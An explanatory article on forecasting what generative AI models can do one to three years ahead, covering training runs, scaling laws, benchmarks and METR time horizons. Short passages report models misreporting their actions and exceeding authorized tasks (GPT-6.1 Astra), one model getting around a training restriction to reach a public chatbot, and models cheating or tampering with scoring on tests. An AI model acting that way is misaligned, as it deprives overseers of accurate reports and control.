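# Forecasting what generative AI models will be able to do one to three years ahead

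## How generative models are made and what a capability forecast says

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text, images, video or computer code in response to a request. Capability forecasting means estimating what future models will be able to do, often before anyone has begun to train them. A capability here is something a model can do at a stated level of reliability under stated test conditions, such as solving 60 percent of a specific set of 500 programming tasks without internet access. "Understands code" is not a capability in this sense because no test could settle whether a model does.

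Such forecasts are needed because of how developers make the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains that these models learn to do tasks from data, while conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote by hand. Developers choose what goes into the training, run it, and then test the model to find out what it can do, rather than building it to a specification.

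### One model, from data to release

Most leading developers publish little about how they train their models. K2-Horizon, a family of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. The K2 Team documents every stage of training in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and released the finished models, the data, the code and 380 saved intermediate versions. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and uses about 23 billion of them on any one piece of text. It trails Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model from Anthropic, on 13 of the 15 measures for which the team gives both scores, so it is a good example of how models are trained but not of what the most capable ones can do.

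The team first had to choose the model's size, its training data and how much computing power to use. The main training run takes up most of the computing budget, so they could not run it several times and keep the best result. They settled the important questions with small trials instead. For example, to decide how much text the model should process between parameter updates, they trained three much smaller models. Halving the planned amount cut the training error by 2.7 to 5.1 percent, so they halved it for the large model too. The evidence was weak, because on text held back from training, the improvement was smaller for two of the small models and the third did worse. Before training the large model, the team also predicted the test scores that each mixture of data would give at full scale, and used these forecasts to choose the mixture.

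Pretraining came next and used 15.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Much of this text was synthetic, meaning generated by software. The model repeatedly predicted the next token, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Forecasters describe the size of such a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which for this model gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

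During the run, developers watch the loss most closely, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A monitoring program checked it every 30 minutes, and the team resumed the run 40 times by going back more than one saved version, nearly always because the loss had jumped. Developers can predict the loss of a large run fairly well from small ones, using fitted formulas called scaling laws. But they can't tell from a low loss whether the model can repair a faulty program or pass a chemistry exam.

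The developer first learns what a model can do when someone runs a saved version of it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark scores that the K2 Team charts for the large model start only in the second phase of pretraining, after about 7 trillion tokens. A single score can also mislead. During a later stage of training, one of the smaller K2-Horizon models dropped about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 15 on school mathematics, with no matching change in loss. The next saved version scored higher on both than the model had before the drop.

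After pretraining, the team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of more carefully selected text, a stage they call mid-training. They then moved to post-training, which improves the model at particular kinds of work. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the simplest kind of reward, used for the open model Apertus. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and computer code earns a reward only if it passes every test. K2-Horizon made a group of 8 to 128 attempts at each task, depending on the subject, and a verifier, either a program or another language model, scored each attempt. Training then made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in attempts that scored above their group's average, and less likely to repeat what it had done in the others. The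 team discarded any group in which all attempts scored the same, because it gave no information about which behaviour to prefer.

They trained five specialist versions this way, merged them into one model, tested it, and used a final round of training on worked demonstrations to close the gaps they had found. All this took about 13 days. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *K2-Horizon* reports a score of 37.8 percent at the end of mid-training and 70.2 percent at release, although the reinforcement learning had included no tasks related to that benchmark. Some of the improvement came from the final round of training, which stopped the model from getting stuck sending interrupt commands for five or more turns in a row, as it had in 12.9 percent of its earlier attempts. A forecast that assumed the released model would score the same as it did after mid-training would have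 been about 32 points too low, even though nearly all of the computing power had already been used by then.

A model needs a harness to do tasks of this kind. The harness is the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions and sets limits on time or cost. The harness that the K2 Team used for Terminal-Bench keeps one terminal session open throughout, so if a command hangs, the model has to work out how to recover. Other harnesses avoid this problem by running each command separately.

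The last steps are a full round of benchmarks, safety tests and release, but people keep learning about the model afterward. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that users can make requests on any subject, so whole areas of a model's ability can stay unknown until somebody asks for them. A discovered capability is an ability that nobody specified in advance and that people found through testing or use.

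### Turning a claim into a forecast

In the claim that models will be good at programming by 2028, "by 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year, and "models" could mean the best one in existence, the best one on sale or a typical one. Two people could accept the claim today, look at the same evidence in 2028 and still disagree about whether it came true.

A usable forecast specifies a quantity, a date and the test conditions, and gives a probability distribution over the possible results. Suppose an institute keeps 500 programming tasks private, and the best model now solves 40 percent of them. The quantity could be the highest score that any publicly available model has reached on those tasks by 31 December 2027. The conditions could be the institute's own harness, no internet access, one attempt per task, a limit of $20 per attempt and scores averaged over three runs. The resolution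 criteria, which are the written rules for deciding the outcome, should also cover awkward cases, such as the institute closing or finding errors in its tasks.

People tend to leave the test conditions out of a forecast, which makes it hard to score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, has a setting for how much intermediate reasoning it does before it acts. *K2-Horizon* reports that the model scores 53.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the medium setting and 80.9 percent at the maximum. A forecast of Luna's score that left out the setting could have been checked against either number, and they are almost 28 points apart.

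The distribution is easiest to write as a quantile forecast, a list of values that the outcome will fall below with stated probabilities. For the invented test it might look like this:

| Probability that the best score is lower | Best score by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 90% | 94% |

The forecaster thinks the score is as likely to be above 78 percent as below it, and gives an 80 percent chance that it will fall between 55 and 94 percent. A reader can also estimate probabilities the forecaster never stated. For example, someone who has to act if models pass 90 percent can draw a straight line between the last two rows, which are on either side of that value. This puts about 81 percent of the probability below 90 percent, leaving roughly a 19 percent chance that the best model reaches it.

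The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Even a good forecast of a benchmark score therefore needs a further argument to support a conclusion about the effect on software companies.

### Where the numbers come from, and how to score them

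*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power and the extension of measured trends. For short-range forecasts, these methods fall into two families. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements, plotted against time or training compute, and extends it. Expert elicitation collects probability forecasts from people through a set procedure, such as a survey, tournament or market. The families overlap in practice, since most experts look at the trends before they answer, and anyone fitting a curve has to judge which points to include.

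One outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, the estimate may still have been right. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20 percent chance, about one in five of them happens. With quantile forecasts, about one outcome in ten should fall below the 10 percent value.

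The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, puts a number on accuracy for questions with a yes-or-no answer. In its usual form it is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. Imagine three forecasters who answer the same ten questions about new models:

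| Forecaster | Probability for events 1–5 (four happened) | Probability for events 6–10 (none happened) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% each | 40% each | 0.240 |
| Ben | 80% each | 10% each | 0.085 |
| Carla | 100% each | 0% each | 0.100 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, as four of the ten events happened, but she scores worst because she never separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. Carla separated them as well as Ben did, but her score is worse than his because of one event that she called certain and that didn't happen. Before averaging, that event added a full point to her total and 0.64 to Ben's.

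Ten questions are far too few to rank real people. Even if Ben's 80 percent forecasts were exactly right, all five of those events would happen about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and Carla would then have beaten him. This is a practical problem in AI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, there are not yet enough settled forecasts to judge anybody's calibration properly.

### Why one to three years

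Forecasts for the next few months are mostly about models that developers have already trained or are training now. Beyond three years, a forecaster has to guess at methods nobody has invented and data centres nobody has planned. Forecasts for the period in between rely partly on what is already known and partly on guesses.

Several generations of models can be released within one to three years. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and post-training can be quicker still. The comparisons in *K2-Horizon* alone include three successive versions of one competitor, GLM-4.7, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. A forecast for two years ahead is therefore about the successors of models that do not exist yet, each with its own choices of data and post-training. The benchmarks used to measure progress can also stop being useful over the same period. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate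 within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

Data centre construction is easier to forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It estimates that the largest in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with the equivalent of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It expects Google DeepMind's Goodnight to reach 2 million in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. It infers a site's power from its cooling capacity, which it warns could be up to twice or half what its model gives. Still, sites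 this large are hard to hide during construction, and Goodnight and Hyperion are already being built. Forecasts for the third year are harder because some of the sites may still be empty land. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Some are much quicker. Epoch AI's data show SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with no computing power in February 2025 and the equivalent of about 280,000 H100 chips that October.

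People also have to act within these one to three years. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A safety team that starts designing such safeguards only when the test results arrive will either delay the release or not have them ready in time. Governments face a slower version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. Sarma and colleagues add that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, a yearly assessment will come too late to inform decisions.

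## Why a training run is harder to predict than a specified software project

The manager of an ordinary software project starts from a specification, a document that lists what the finished program must do. A payroll program, for example, must calculate tax, print payslips and pay every employee on the last working day of the month. The manager knows all this before anyone writes code, but can only estimate the cost and the finishing date. Someone planning a training run can estimate its cost and duration fairly well from the size of the model, the amount of text and the price of computing time, but nobody can work out from these what the model will be able to do.

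### Estimating a project from its specification

Software estimators have long known that they can't put a price on a product that nobody has defined. Boehm, in *Software Engineering Economics*, a survey of estimation methods from 1983, points out that an unfinished specification describes a whole range of products, each with its own cost. Early in a project, the team may not know whether clerks or computer specialists will use the program, or whether it must handle text as well as numbers. As they settle such questions, the estimate gets tighter:

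| Point in the project | Range around the estimate | Range for an estimate of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| First ideas | factor of 4 | $250,000 to $4 million |
| Concept chosen | factor of 2 | $500,000 to $2 million |
| Requirements written | factor of 1.5 | $670,000 to $1.5 million |
| Design finished | factor of 1.25 | $800,000 to $1.25 million |

Boehm meant each range to contain the true cost 80 percent of the time. On a graph, the ranges form a narrowing funnel that software engineers call the cone of uncertainty. Steve McConnell popularized the diagram, and *The Cone of Uncertainty*, an article from his company Construx, explains that the range narrows only when people make decisions that rule out possibilities. It widens again if they redefine the product.

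Early design decisions determine much less about the result of a training run than about the result of a specified software project. When the K2 Team chose the size of their model and the amount of training text, they largely determined how much computation pretraining would need, but not what the model would be able to do.

The same problem affects the estimator's usual tools. One is to split the project into components, estimate the cost of each and add them up. Jones, in *Estimating Software Costs*, ranks such a detailed breakdown as more rigorous than a rule of thumb for the whole project. In a payroll program, the component that prints payslips corresponds to something the customer asked for, so a list of components is also a list of what the program will do. A training run has parts too, such as data collection, pretraining and post-training, and a planner can estimate the cost of each.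 But pretraining has no separate parts for arithmetic and translation. Post-training comes closer, since a team can train specifically for mathematics or programming. Even then, a model can improve at tasks that its reinforcement learning left out, as K2-Horizon did at command-line work.

Estimators also count things. Some of the cost models that Boehm reviews use the number of routines, data items or output formats in the planned program. His own model, COCOMO, starts from the expected number of instructions. Boehm works through the example of communications software for a new electronic funds transfer network, with 10,000 instructions. For a demanding project of this type the formula is

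effort in person-months = 2.8 × (thousands of instructions)^1.20

which gives 2.8 × 10^1.20, or about 44 person-months. The estimator then multiplies the result by adjustments for 15 characteristics of the project. A need for high reliability adds 15 percent, for example, and very complex code adds 30 percent.

The rule of six operations per parameter per token similarly estimates how much computing a training run will take. COCOMO and the basic scaling laws are both power laws, in which doubling the input always multiplies the output by the same factor. But an estimator uses COCOMO to predict the work needed to build known features, while a developer uses a scaling law to predict the training loss that a known amount of computing will produce, and training loss is not something customers ask for.

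Forecasting from a reference class, meaning a set of similar finished projects, also works less well for training runs. A company that has built twenty payroll systems can look up what they cost. The developer of a leading model has only a handful of earlier models to compare it with, and the new model usually differs from all of them in size, data and post-training at once. If the new model is meant to do something none of the earlier ones could, the reference class contains no example of success.

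When an estimate is too uncertain, Boehm suggests gathering more information, for instance by building a quick prototype of the riskiest parts. Developers use small training runs as prototypes when choosing a mixture of training data. These runs are less useful for predicting what a large model will be able to do because, as Ganguli and colleagues observe, many of the most surprising abilities appear only in large models.

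### Smooth error and abrupt abilities

That observation comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They acknowledge that others had made the individual points, which they put together to examine the implications for companies and governments.

A model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase parameters, data and computing power together. Ganguli and colleagues compare the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the gain from the others. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the measurements lie very close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Models with a lower loss also do better on average across many tasks. The relationship is still standard background in the field, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*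 (2026) describes it in much the same terms.

Scores on a particular task can stay low as models get larger, then rise sharply. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was correct 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion 80 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing would score 25 percent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent. In a test of Google models that write programs, the share of correct programs barely changed over a hundredfold increase in parameters, then rose from 6 to 13 percent when the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion.

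Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Any one task makes up a tiny part of what the loss measures, so the score on it can change quickly while the average moves slowly. The change may be less sudden than the examples suggest. GPT-3's jump from 8 to 80 percent was between two models, one 13 times the size of the other, and a gradual rise between those sizes would have produced the same two scores. Either way, a forecaster who had seen only the small models would have had little reason to expect 80 percent.

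A model can have abilities that stay hidden until a user asks for them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had trained GPT-3 further solely to run the game. But players found inputs that made the model discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of what GPT-3 could do.

To test the point, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of increasing size descriptions of criminal defendants and asked them to predict whether each would reoffend, a task they believe nobody should give to a language model. They used data on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, including risk scores from a program called COMPAS. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS.

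The model's errors also differed by race. COMPAS is 1.92 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants. The largest model's ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race. Ganguli and colleagues warn that such data contain errors and biases, and neither set of predictions was accurate enough to rely on. Still, a model trained to continue text performed nearly as well as COMPAS, which was built for the task, and its developers discovered this only by testing it.

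A model's outputs are hard to predict even when the model and the request are fixed. When asked to say something offensive, one assistant listed offences by other AI systems and made up some of the details. Yet toxic language in general increased smoothly with model size. Some behaviours therefore follow a trend, and a forecaster has to measure them to find out which.

A company can calculate in advance what a given improvement in loss will cost, which makes a large investment less risky, but it may learn about harmful abilities only after it has spent the money. Ganguli and colleagues expected this combination to speed up development.

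In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) puts more weight on the precision of loss predictions, which he calls "unusual in the history of software". OpenAI predicted an important overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1 percent of the final model's resources. A software manager can't predict the quality of a finished payroll system by building a thousandth of it. By Boehm's ranges, a project with complete requirements can still easily cost one and a half times its estimate.

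Bowman describes developers who train a larger model as "buying a mystery box" because they have good reason to expect valuable new abilities but can't say which ones. He points to 202 tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark, where scores tend to rise with scale overall, but scores on individual tasks may rise gradually, jump, stay level, fall or go up and down.

People appear to have discovered two of GPT-3's best-known abilities only after OpenAI had trained it. One, according to Bowman, was few-shot learning on practical tasks, which means picking up a new task from a handful of examples in the request. The other was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps on a hard problem and does better as a result. People discovered this second ability several months after GPT-3 had become widely available. Earlier scores understated what the model could do on such problems,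 however careful the testers were.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers still make important discoveries about a model at the end of the process. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human supervision, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because of its findings in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

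The new model had improved in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The same training may have caused both changes, but there is too little public evidence to tell. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them.

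These tests measured how the model tends to behave, and a highly capable model can fail them, so the case matters more for forecasts of dates than for forecasts of capability. OpenAI missed the October date because of test results that nobody could have obtained before there was a model to test. It had not announced a failed training run or a chip shortage.

Training schedules can slip in the same way. On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Mint reports that the company then halted training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. The cost and date of a training run are therefore only fairly predictable, and the release date is less so.

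### Four sources of surprise

Training runs produce surprises partly because a model's training loss is only weakly related to what it can do. A forecaster who knew GPT-3's loss exactly would still not have known how well it could add. Scores on the task itself from a series of models are a better guide. They help least when every existing model scores close to zero, because forecasters can't tell from those scores when improvement will begin.

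Better prompting and tools can raise a model's scores after training, as chain-of-thought reasoning did for GPT-3. Researchers call testers' efforts to get a model's best performance "capability elicitation". Surprises from better elicitation are mostly upward, because people keep the techniques that work. A forecast of the best score by a certain date therefore has to account for better use of existing models as well as new models.

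Other abilities go unnoticed because nobody runs the right test. The reoffending experiment is an example. The usual remedy, a wider probability distribution, doesn't help because a forecaster can't give a probability to a question nobody has thought to ask. Even if every dangerous ability on a forecaster's list is unlikely, the model may have one that isn't on the list. More varied testing helps, and so does giving outsiders access to the model, as the players of AI Dungeon showed by accident.

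Finally, developers may use methods invented after the forecast is made, and this becomes more likely the further ahead the forecast looks. In 2023 Bowman listed three common ways of adapting a pretrained model to a task: writing a prompt, training on human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning based on the judgements of human testers or users. A forecaster who had taken that list as complete would have missed the automatic scoring that the K2 Team relied on in 2026.

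### How badly ordinary software goes wrong

Ordinary software projects are less predictable than the comparison so far suggests. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. For the 4,677 projects with comparable figures, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its managers had expected. The mean was 1.8, because some projects cost far more than estimated. The worst overrun relative to budget was on a small job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

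A short correction, *Author's clarification* (2023), gives the underlying counts. Costs exceeded the estimate in 1,870 projects and were more than double in 495, or about 11 percent of the total. Above that point the overruns follow a power law. Of the projects that cost more than double, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is roughly

(x / 2)^−1.3

For x = 10 the formula gives 12 percent, so about one in eight of them should cost more than ten times the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the most extreme overruns were even more common than the formula implies. A manager who assumed a normal distribution (a bell curve) would badly underestimate these risks.

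The full record is probably worse, because the data leave out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers approached agreed to take part. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), a study of 1,355 public-sector projects, found that the typical project had no cost overrun, but that projects took 24 percent longer than planned on average.

Forecasting a project by splitting it into parts can also be unreliable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts depend on each other. They simulated a project with 300 components, made one go over budget at random and let the overrun spread to the components linked to it. The results of 5,000 runs were close to a power law. The simulation makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the researchers chose the pattern of links, though they based it on earlier studies.

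Boehm's cone is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He says in a footnote that he set the ranges "subjectively". Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty* traces how later writers cited his opinion as a measured result. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) compared the cone with records of 106 projects at the software company Landmark Graphics. The projects took twice as long on average as first estimated, which doesn't fit a cone that allows equally for early and late finishes.

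Much software development is exploratory too. A team making a new phone app may release a rough version, watch how people use it and change the plan every few weeks, so the app's features are as uncertain as its cost. Even a fully specified project may finish on budget by dropping some promised features. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured cost but not whether the finished systems met their users' needs, so their figures can't be used to tell how often this happens.

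Developers choose which abilities to improve, collect data for them and repeat parts of post-training when the scores are disappointing, as the K2 Team did in their final round. Contrasting a software project's fixed list of features with a training run's unknown one therefore exaggerates the difference.

Programmers who want a payroll program to handle a new tax write the code for it, and if the result is wrong they can look for the faulty lines. They may finish late and over budget, but they decide what to build. Model developers can make an ability more likely by choosing data and rewards, but they then have to test the model to find out whether it has that ability.

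People can also discover new abilities in a model months after its release. Ordinary programs can surprise people too, for example with security holes, but a payroll program doesn't turn out to have an unrelated skill such as translation.

### What a forecasting method needs

Forecasters have to start from measurements of earlier models on the ability in question, or on something close to it, and then judge how far the next models will depart from that record and why. They can't derive a list of abilities from a developer's plan the way an estimator derives a cost from a software specification, though the plan does help them estimate how much computing power the next models will have.

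A forecast of the best score anyone achieves should allow for better prompts and tools, but most of those gains don't count if the forecast is for one fixed harness. The record score on an unchanged test can't fall, so all the uncertainty lies above today's value. A particular future model, however, can score lower than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in two safety evaluations.

No single forecasting method covers all four sources of surprise. Past scores contain little information about techniques that nobody has invented, and experts who might foresee a new technique may be poor at judging how much it will raise scores. Boehm reached a similar conclusion about software and advised estimators to combine methods with different weaknesses, compare the results and look again wherever they disagree.

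Forecasts also need revising whenever someone tests an important new model, because the test can replace a guess with a measurement. A forecast about publicly available models needs a separate estimate of the delay between training and release. Anyone whose forecast of the best public model at the end of October 2026 relied on GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to remove it a month before that date.

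## Choosing a quantity that can be forecast and checked

A forecaster who starts from earlier models needs a quantity that has already been measured on them and will still separate good models from better ones when the forecast falls due. The usual candidates are the score on one benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, a time horizon, a yes-or-no milestone and an outcome in real work.

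### Benchmark scores and indexes

A benchmark score is easy to forecast because anyone can look up the past values, but it may not stay useful for long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Gopher scored 60 percent. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9 percent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and since 2024 leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93 percent without cheating.

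Forecasting the best MMLU score three years ahead was useful in 2020 but nearly worthless by 2023, because by then almost any forecaster would have put the 2026 score in the same narrow band. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor, may also become too predictable to be worth forecasting. It rose from 13.4 percent at the exam's release in early 2025 to 44.7 percent by April 2026.

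The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can stay useful longer than a single benchmark because Epoch AI estimates each model's score from many benchmarks and can add harder ones as the old ones saturate. But a score of 160, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, repeats a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success, but it is based on a limited sample of models. The mix of benchmarks could also change over three years, and a model that is unusually good at the newer kind of test would then gain points without being better at anything else.

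### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

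METR starts by timing people on its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of 2 and 8 hours count as 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from quality checks.

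The model then attempts each task six times, in a harness that METR has tuned on a smaller, separate set of tasks. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50 percent horizon, one can write the curve as

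probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, whatever the value of k. Setting it to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80 percent horizon of h / 4^(1/k). For an invented model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and k = 1, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Probability that the model succeeds |
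|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

This model's 80 percent horizon is 4 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has similar horizons on METR's charts: at least 16 hours at 50 percent and about 4 hours at 80 percent.

The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

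Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that 50 percent is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work, and that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80 or 95 percent. The invented model above would have a 95 percent horizon of about 50 minutes. This is a good reason to forecast the 80 percent horizon. A much higher threshold is impractical because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

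### What an hour on METR's scale means

METR's contractors lack the background a regular employee would have on each task, so METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most work because a program has to be able to score them. Models do much worse when people judge the whole result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, so the number of hours forecast for software doesn't carry over to other work.

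Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The sampling problem affects the length of the horizons more than their growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis counted failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

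If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are all off by the same factor, the error has little effect on the accuracy of a forecast of METR's future figure, because that figure will contain the same error. But the error matters if someone reads the forecast as a claim about jobs.

Equal steps on the scale may also need unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A three-year forecast will probably depend on tasks far longer than most of those in the data, and at those lengths difficulty could level off again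 or rise steeply.

### The ceiling on the time horizon

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The hardest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, take people about 30 hours, and very few take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described this enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

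The result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less.

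When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The published "at least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, which can show whether a model has passed 10 hours but not whether it has passed 30.

Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures, and there are too few other long tasks near the ceiling to steady the result. A forecast of 50 hours could have been far too high or far too low, depending on the scoring.

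METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

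Longer tasks would let METR measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Future versions will probably rely more on estimated human times, which makes the hours less certain. For a three-year forecast, the time horizon is most useful as a threshold, with a rule for judging the forecast if METR can't measure that high.

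### Milestones and outcomes in real work

A yes-or-no milestone has no maximum score and stays informative until the event happens. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A forecaster could therefore predict whether METR staff will judge an AI-designed evaluation useful by the end of 2029.

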